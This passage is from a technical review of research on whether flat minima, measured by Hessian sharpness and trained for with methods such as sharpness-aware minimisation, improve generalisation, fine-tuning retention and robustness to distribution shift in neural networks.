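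The sparse solution β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than the dense solution β = (½, ½, ½, ½), because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2. The dense solution is flatter in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is ½ rather than 1. Sparse solutions tend to generalise better if only a few inputs matter in the true relationship, and dense ones if all of them matter a little. In a test with 200 inputs, 90 per cent of them irrelevant, the average-case measure had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing that measure required knowing that the true relationship was sparse.

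### Training for flatness directly

If flatness helps, an optimiser that seeks it should generalise better. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Finding that maximum exactly would take too long, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it:

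1. Compute the mini-batch gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the mini-batch gradient there.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary step using the gradient from the uphill point.

"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" (2020) motivates its method with a bound: with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights w, plus a term that grows with |w|²/ρ². The bound doesn't conflict with the objection that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the network's outputs, because rescaling also changes |w|.

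Each SAM step computes two gradients, so the SGD runs in the CIFAR comparisons could last up to twice as many epochs as the SAM runs. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Network and data | SGD | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| PyramidNet with heavy regularisation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 epochs | 22.9 | 22.5 |
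| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 20.9 | 18.4 |

SAM helped even more when some training labels were wrong. With 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, it reached 93.4 per cent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 68.8 per cent for SGD. SAM also found flatter minima. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, λ_max at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM.

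The step-size limit explains much of this drop. Suppose the gradient lies along a direction with curvature λ. On a quadratic, the gradient at the uphill point is larger by the factor 1 + ρλ/|g|, so SAM behaves like gradient descent with a step size larger by that factor. The loss falls only if

ηλ·(1 + ρλ/|g|) < 2

With a step size of η = 0.1 and a SAM perturbation radius of ρ = 0.1, plain gradient descent allows a curvature of up to 20. SAM allows up to 10 when the gradient norm |g| is 1, and about 1.4 when it is 0.01. Long and Bartlett (2024) derived the SAM limit in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* and tested it on a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small language model. Sharpness followed the predicted limit closely on the image tasks and substantially agreed with it on the language model. Sharpness fell early in training, while the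 loss was still high.

A result from Foret and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that flatness of the full training loss is what helps. They split the data into groups of m examples and made a separate uphill move for each group. Smaller groups gave better test accuracy, and sharpness measured on smaller groups predicted the generalisation gap better. If flatness of the full training loss were the cause, a single uphill move for the whole training set should have worked best.

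### Changing λ_max and watching test accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, used several training methods to lower λ_max and checked whether test accuracy improved. Most runs trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99 per cent training accuracy. The dropout runs used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

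| Change | λ_max | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger η, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger η, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Larger η and S, same ratio | falls | about the same |
| Larger ρ in SAM, small batches | falls | rises |
| Larger ρ in SAM, large batches | falls | no gain, sometimes a small loss |
| Dropout probability well above 0.2 | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation, large η | about the same | rises |

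With small batches, the results match the usual view that flatter minima generalise better. With large batches, λ_max stayed close to 2/η, the edge of stability, and raising η to lower it stopped improving accuracy beyond some point. There is also no level of λ_max below which a network generalises well. Some small-batch runs were much more accurate than large-batch runs with about the same λ_max.

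In the noise-scale theory of 2017, η/S determines both the width of the minimum and the accuracy. The runs with η = 0.005 and S = 100 had the same η/S as those with η = 0.025 and S = 500. Accuracy was about the same in both, as the theory predicts, but λ_max was lower at the higher learning rate. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation.

None of these changes affects λ_max alone, so a harmful side effect could have cancelled a benefit from flatness. Very strong dropout, for example, may leave the network too little capacity. The appendix also reports an exception in which SAM with batch normalisation improved accuracy at large batch sizes too, although this comes from a single run per setting. Kaur and colleagues stress that their findings concern λ_max and may not hold for other measures, such as the Hessian trace.

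*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reports that several forms of regularisation tended to raise λ_max in a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 while improving generalisation. Nudged-SGD also reached much sharper minima than SGD without losing accuracy. Together, these experiments are good evidence that a lower λ_max isn't what makes the usual training methods generalise.

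### Equally flat networks, one of which only memorises

Even if some sharp minima generalise, the flattest ones might always do so. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this claim in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a problem they could analyse exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They used two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

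When the network fits every training example exactly, the trace is

Tr(H) = (2/N) · [sum of |∇f(x_i)|² over the training examples]

where f is the network's output. A flat minimum is therefore one where small changes in the weights barely change the outputs on the training data. If the units in the first layer have a bias (a constant added to their input), each example contributes at least 2√(d + 1) to the sum. With d = 30, the trace can't be below 4√31 ≈ 22.3.

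Two very different networks reach this minimum. One has four active units that respond to the four combinations of the first two inputs, and it is correct on every input. The other has one unit per training example that responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero for every input outside the training set. With 100 training examples and about a billion possible inputs, it is wrong on all but one input in ten million. Biases make the second network possible. Without a bias, a unit that outputs zero for x responds to −x unless its weighted input is exactly zero, so it can't respond to just one of all possible inputs.

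Wen and colleagues proved which architectures have flat minima that memorise the training data without generalising. They then trained each architecture on 100 30-dimensional examples, using SAM with one example per step.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | yes | yes |
| With bias | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
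| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with a bias term, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and began to decline after 4,000 epochs. Even the lowest possible sharpness is therefore not sufficient for good generalisation. In the setting in the last row, flat memorising solutions also exist, but SAM avoided them. Something other than flatness must have led it to a solution that generalised, and Wen and colleagues don't know what.

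In networks without a bias, every flattest minimum generalises once the number of examples slightly exceeds d. The proof shows that a low trace limits the size of the weights, which limits how complicated the function can be. Flatness can therefore act as regularisation, depending on the architecture and the data. These results come from one artificial task and small networks.

### What a large step rules out

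The step-size limit can also constrain the learned function. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier proofs that SGD with large steps favours functions whose output is not too sensitive to the input. For a two-layer ReLU network with a single input x, a version of the argument has four steps.

1. The network computes f(x) = sum of v_j·max(0, w_j x + b_j), which consists of straight segments. Where unit j switches on, the slope changes by c_j = |v_j w_j|.
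2. At a minimum that fits all the data, the formula for the trace has a counterpart for λ_max. With squared error, λ_max is at least 2|ḡ|², where ḡ is the average of ∇f over the training examples.
3. Let P_j be the share of training inputs for which unit j is on, and e_j their average distance from the point where it switches on. The average derivative with respect to b_j has size |v_j|P_j, and the one with respect to v_j has size |w_j|P_j e_j. Since y² + z² is at least 2|yz|, unit j adds at least 2c_j P_j² e_j to |ḡ|².
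4. Gradient descent can stay at the minimum only if λ_max is at most 2/η, so

sum of c_j P_j² e_j ≤ 1/(2η)

A large step size therefore limits how much the function can bend, except near the ends of the data, where P_j and e_j are small. Suppose the true relationship is a flat line, and the training set has 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 whose labels alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 because of noise. For the function to pass through every point, its slope must change by about 20 at each one. Since P²e averages 1/32 over these inputs, the sum is about 62, and the minimum is stable only for η below about 0.008. With 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.00008. With enough data, a network trained at any fixed step size can't settle at a minimum that fits the noise exactly.

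This protection depends on the input being one-dimensional. In one dimension, a unit that switches on in the middle of the data is active for every example on one side, so P_j is large. In many dimensions, a unit can respond to a single training example, so P_j is 1/N and the limit on c_j nearly disappears. The memorising network of Wen and colleagues has units like this. Its trace of 22.3 is spread evenly over 100 eigenvalues of 0.22, so gradient descent can stay at that solution with any η up to 9. The network that always answers correctly has the same trace, but its λ_max is about 3, which limits η to about 0.65. Increasing the full-batch step size would therefore rule out the correct network before the memorising one.

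Small batches restore some of the protection against memorisation. If each step uses one example, the curvature for example i is 22.3 along the direction that matters for it, so the memorising solution is stable only for η below 0.09. Data with more structure than random corners of a cube may also offer fewer ways to isolate single examples.

### Recent disagreements about what flatness measures

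Some researchers still regard flatness as necessary for generalisation, provided the measure is unaffected by rescaling. Their evidence includes grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and begins to generalise only much later. Han and colleagues (2025) trained networks while preventing relative flatness from reaching low values, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* reports that this kept the networks from leaving the memorisation phase. This is potentially stronger evidence than a correlation across hyperparameters because the researchers intervened directly on the flatness term.

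*A Function-Centric Perspective*, from October 2025, argues instead that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. In its synthetic tasks, networks that had to separate two classes with a tighter boundary ended in sharper minima but still classified new points perfectly. The paper also compares ResNets, VGGs and vision Transformers trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often had sharper minima, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, relative flatness and the average rise in loss after small random moves. They also had better test accuracy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Among 240 ResNet-18 minima on CIFAR-10, flatter minima tended to have smaller generalisation gaps without regularisation, but not with augmentation and SAM.

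SAM can lower λ_max from 24 to 1.0 and still end in sharper minima by other measures. Confidence may explain part of the difference. For two classes, relative flatness contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. This factor is about 0.001 for an unregularised network that gives its training labels a probability of 0.999. For a network that reaches only 0.9 because augmentation makes training harder, the factor is 0.09, which is 90 times as large. If the two networks were otherwise alike, the regularised one would look sharper. This explanation is compatible with the function-based view, because confidence is a property of the function. But that view is hard to test on image classifiers, because it uses "function complexity" to interpret results.

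Opazo raised a different problem in September 2026. The exact relative flatness of the last layer is costly to use in training, and Han and colleagues used a simpler upper bound:

|W|² · |h|² · (1 − |p|²)

where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the outputs equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. It does change |W|². Take two classes with weights 1 and −1 and h = 1. The exact measure and the upper bound are both 0.42. Adding 1 to both weights gives 2 and 0, and the bound doubles to 0.84. Adding 10 instead gives 11 and 9, and the bound is 42, although the exact measure is still 0.42 and the network makes the same predictions.

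A penalty on this bound can therefore push two networks in different directions even if they compute the same function. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step, and showed that subtracting the average class vector from W removes the problem. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, regularising flatness strongly suppressed generalisation, and the effect was reversible. The argument from grokking depends on this regularisation specifically delaying generalisation after memorisation, and the evidence for that was less consistent.

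The same upper bound also fails as a guarantee of robustness, which is how Walter and colleagues used it in 2026. They treated the loss as flat around each training example because the average gradient at a minimum is zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two with one label and one with the other. The three gradients average to zero, although none of them is zero. Changing the input by 1 per cent raises the loss on one example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the bound allows.

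## Sharpness and transfer to new data and tasks, 2020–2026

The experiments on generalisation tested networks on new examples from the same source as their training data, but many networks are used in harder conditions. Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, training it further on a different and much smaller dataset. Or they leave the weights unchanged and use the network on data from another distribution, such as sketches when it was trained on photographs. Both are called transfer, but flatness would have to help each in a different way.

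Fine-tuning moves the weights. Let H be the Hessian of the pre-training loss at the pre-trained weights and Δ the total move. If the gradient is close to zero, the pre-training loss rises by about

½ · ΔᵀHΔ = ½ · |Δ|² · κ

where κ is the curvature along Δ. With |Δ| = 0.1 and κ = 50, it rises by 0.25. Halving the curvature halves the rise, and halving the move cuts it to a quarter. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this formula to describe forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before tuning. It doesn't cover how well the model learns the new task. The rescaling objection has less force here than it has for generalisation. Two copies of the same function can forget by different amounts, because fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular parameterisation.

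When the data shift, the weights stay fixed but the loss surface changes. This change is usually modeled as a sideways shift of the surface by some distance δ, which leaves a network in a valley of curvature λ at a height of ½λδ² above the new minimum. A flat valley is then safer if δ is the same for flat and sharp valleys, but δ can differ. For example, rescaling a network's weights can make its valley 100 times as sharp without changing its outputs on any data. The rescaled network has the same loss on the shifted data, so its valley must have shifted only a tenth as far.

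### Equal pre-training loss, different downstream accuracy

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for language models that differ in sharpness but not in pre-training loss. They trained models to fill in masked words in three artificial datasets, generated by a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that each emit a word) and the language model OPT. The models were Transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights, except on the Markov data, where they were LSTMs (networks that read text one word at a time) with 10 million to 135 million. Because the researchers knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss. For the grammar, the downstream tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's parse tree with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's internal signals.

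The table compares versions of a Transformer with 235 million weights. The lowest possible loss is 3.196.

| Pre-training | Loss | Accuracy, task A (%) | Accuracy, task B (%) | Accuracy, task C (%) | Tr(H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 | 50.2 | 19.3 |
| True word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 | – | – |

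In the last row, the classifier receives the exact probabilities of the masked word instead of a network's signals. This classifier does worst, so predicting words perfectly isn't enough to do well on the other tasks. The adversarial run added an objective designed to hurt downstream performance, and it also ended up sharper. This is a weak test of whether flatness helps downstream performance, since the objective could have lowered accuracy and raised the trace separately.

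Two other comparisons avoid this problem. When Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss levelled off, the trace kept falling and downstream accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the Markov data. As they increased the model's size, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on the grammar data rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. The first comparison is more convincing, because larger models may have better features for reasons unrelated to flatness.

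Liu and colleagues also have a theory of why the trace falls. A language model at the lowest possible loss predicts the true probabilities, and under that condition the gradient covariance C equals H. Its gradient noise never vanishes, because even a perfect model can't be certain of the missing word. They prove that SGD then drifts along the set of minima towards a lower Tr(H), at a rate inversely proportional to the batch size. The proof is for plain SGD with a learning rate close to zero, but the experiments used AdamW.

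For a toy language of matching brackets, Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to downstream tasks. This solution counts how many more right brackets than left ones a sentence has. Sharper solutions predict the masked bracket from random features whose contributions largely cancel. The network has no bias terms, and Wen and colleagues later found that the flattest minima generalise in two-layer networks without them.

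A linear probe doesn't change the pre-trained weights, so resistance to forgetting can't explain any of these results. If flatness matters here, it must be associated with better features.

### Longer pre-training and sensitivity to change

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but the fine-tuned model did not. After 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, the fine-tuned model scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test than after 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights did not show it at up to 3 trillion tokens.

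All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this confounder, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. For noise of a given size, the damage grew steadily with the length of pre-training. If the noise has variance γ² for every weight, the average rise in loss at a minimum is about ½γ²·Tr(H), so this test roughly measures the trace. (Their noise was scaled to each weight's initial distribution, which gives a weighted trace.)

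Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. With the best rate for each model, long pre-training still eventually raised the loss on web text after fine-tuning for four of the six tasks, and raised the loss on the new task for two.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. In a network of width d, the loss after adding noise changes by

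(2dγ² − σ) · σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, and one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Extra training is therefore harmful once only weak features are left to learn. The model doesn't assume a high or low learning rate, so it competes with any explanation based on step size alone.

Liu and colleagues found that longer training helped in their experiments on artificial datasets. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because pre-training can converge on those datasets but rarely does on web-scale data.

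### Learning-rate schedules for language models

If low learning rates allow sharpening, the usual practice of lowering the rate late in pre-training may make models harder to fine-tune. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), using models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They compared a constant rate after warm-up with three kinds of decay, then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data at a range of learning rates. In some runs they added mid-training, a further stage on curated text, before fine-tuning. The table shows how the constant rate performed relative to the best decaying schedule on each measure.

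| Model and training | Difference in loss before tuning | Difference in average score after tuning (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens and mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

The constant rate always gave a worse base model but a better model after tuning, although the gains were small. In the 1B models, decay also left Tr(H) two to three times as high as the constant rate did. Across schedules, the trace had a correlation of −0.709 with the score after tuning, but there were only seven schedules, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Decay raised the trace on both the pre-training text and the instruction data, so these runs can't show which of the two losses matters.

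Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights with either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well. When the 60-million-weight models were fine-tuned on computer code, the pre-training loss rose by about 0.5 for AdamW and 0.1 for SAM. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pre-training loss, so the benefit was not simply that of stopping training early. Higher peak learning rates in pre-training also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. Lowering the rate over only the last 5 per cent of pre-training was best for fine-tuning, whereas lowering it over the last 20 per cent gave the best base model.

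They also stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which perturbs the weights without introducing a new task or new features. At the largest token budgets, this raised the loss two to three times as much after training with AdamW as after training with SAM. This is the clearest evidence that the curvature of the pre-training loss matters in itself.

A larger test continued training OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, for 50 billion more with SAM or AdamW. The SAM model was slightly worse before tuning, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. Its score then fell 31 per cent less than the AdamW model's after tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less on another, 35 per cent less on general instructions and 40 per cent less under 4-bit storage. SAM showed no benefit when the models were tuned on text about music, and Watts and colleagues don't know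 why.

The formula for forgetting only partly fits these results. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered κ, the curvature of the pre-training loss along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, but the formula usually overestimated forgetting. Its predictions were close at small token budgets and far off at large ones, where forgetting was worst. A different quadratic measure, from Kalra and colleagues, is the curvature of one loss along the update direction of another. They used it to choose how much pre-training text to mix into the fine-tuning data so that a model specialises without forgetting too much.

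Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, looked only at pre-training, in models of 93 and 170 million weights. After the first update sharpness was very high, and it then fell quickly. Runs that reached a high learning rate within 16 steps had loss spikes and plateaus, and higher peak rates needed longer warm-ups, within limits. Later in training, small batches gave wider valleys and large batches deeper ones. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the temperature picture from the noise-scale theory, in which training favours valleys with a low value of

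L + (τ/2) · log det H

where τ is proportional to η/S and det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Cutting η by 16, raising S by 16, or changing both by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training. This reached nearly the same loss as using large batches throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens. It lowers η/S at the end of training, as learning-rate decay does. If Yano and colleagues are right about why decay hurts, models trained this way should also be harder to fine-tune. Zhou and colleagues didn't test downstream tasks, but such a test would be a good check on that explanation.

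### Learning rate, sharpness and features

A high learning rate also changes what a network learns. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, studied this mainly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained at a fixed rate and then either continued at a small one or averaged the weights over several epochs. They call the small-rate stage fine-tuning, but it uses the same data, so it tests training schedules rather than transfer.

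Only a narrow band of initial learning rates, just above the highest rate at which training converges, reliably gave the best final accuracy. After training began in that band, switching to any small rate led to equally good solutions, with no barrier on the straight line between them. Much higher initial rates led to worse and more varied solutions.

To see which features the networks used, the team built a task with 16 pairs of numbers, any one of which was enough to give the right answer, and tested small networks on inputs where only one pair was informative. After training at low learning rates, the networks did about equally poorly on every pair. In the best band of rates, they relied heavily on a few pairs and did well on those. On CIFAR-10, they relied on detail of medium fineness, which they still recognised when the researchers filtered everything else out of the images.

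Sharpness followed accuracy less closely. Among learning rates at which training converges, higher ones gave flatter and more accurate solutions, but above that range the relation was more complicated. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open how sharpness and feature selection are connected. A learning-rate sweep can't settle the question because it changes both. Using SAM at a fixed learning rate is a better test, and the results suggest that curvature is a cause of forgetting, though SAM may also change the features.

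### Data from a shifted distribution

Domain generalisation is the task of training on several kinds of data and predicting on a kind that was absent from training. The PACS dataset, for instance, has photographs, cartoons, art paintings and sketches of the same seven classes, and researchers hold out one style at a time. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, argue that flat minima do better at this. They prove that the loss on the new domain is, with high probability, below the sum of three terms:

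1. the highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights,
2. half the average difference between the training domains and the new one,
3. a term for the complexity of the network and the number of examples.

Only the first term measures flatness. The second depends on the data and is the same for every set of weights, so the bound doesn't show that a flat minimum is less affected by the shift.

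The SWAD method averages the weights from every step between the point where validation loss stops improving and the point where it clearly rises. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
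| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

On PACS, the loss rose less around SWAD's solutions than around those of ordinary training or SAM, in both the training domains and the held-out one. SWAD's gains in accuracy are consistent, but they may not come from flatness alone, because averaging also cancels much of the noise in the weights, and choosing when to start and stop averaging guards against overfitting.

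Fine-tuning experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues gave contrary evidence. They studied the base CLIP model, which was pre-trained to match images with captions, and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. Adaptive sharpness on the ImageNet training loss did not predict which models had the lowest ImageNet test error. On drawings and other renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen to be difficult, the correlation between sharpness and error was consistently negative, so flatter models tended to make more errors.

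The models that did badly on shifted images were those fine-tuned at high learning rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation is that small rates preserve CLIP's original features, which came from a far larger dataset than ImageNet. This fits the formula for forgetting. A high learning rate in pre-training lowers the curvature κ of the pre-training loss, which reduces later forgetting, while a high rate in fine-tuning increases the distance |Δ|, which increases forgetting even if the weights end up in a flatter region of the new loss. These results don't contradict those of Watts and colleagues, who measured the curvature of a different loss, but they are evidence against using flatness on the fine-tuning data to predict robustness.

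But preserved features can't be the whole explanation, because the 56 vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet showed a negative correlation on the same shifted sets when the team did not normalise the outputs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues removed the learning rate as a factor for BERT by comparing 50 copies that were fine-tuned on the sentence-inference dataset MNLI and differed only in their random seed. The copies had very similar accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS, a test set in which cues such as shared words lead to wrong answers, ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative. With 50 models, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so a weak relation could have gone undetected, but not one strong enough to explain a tenfold range in accuracy.
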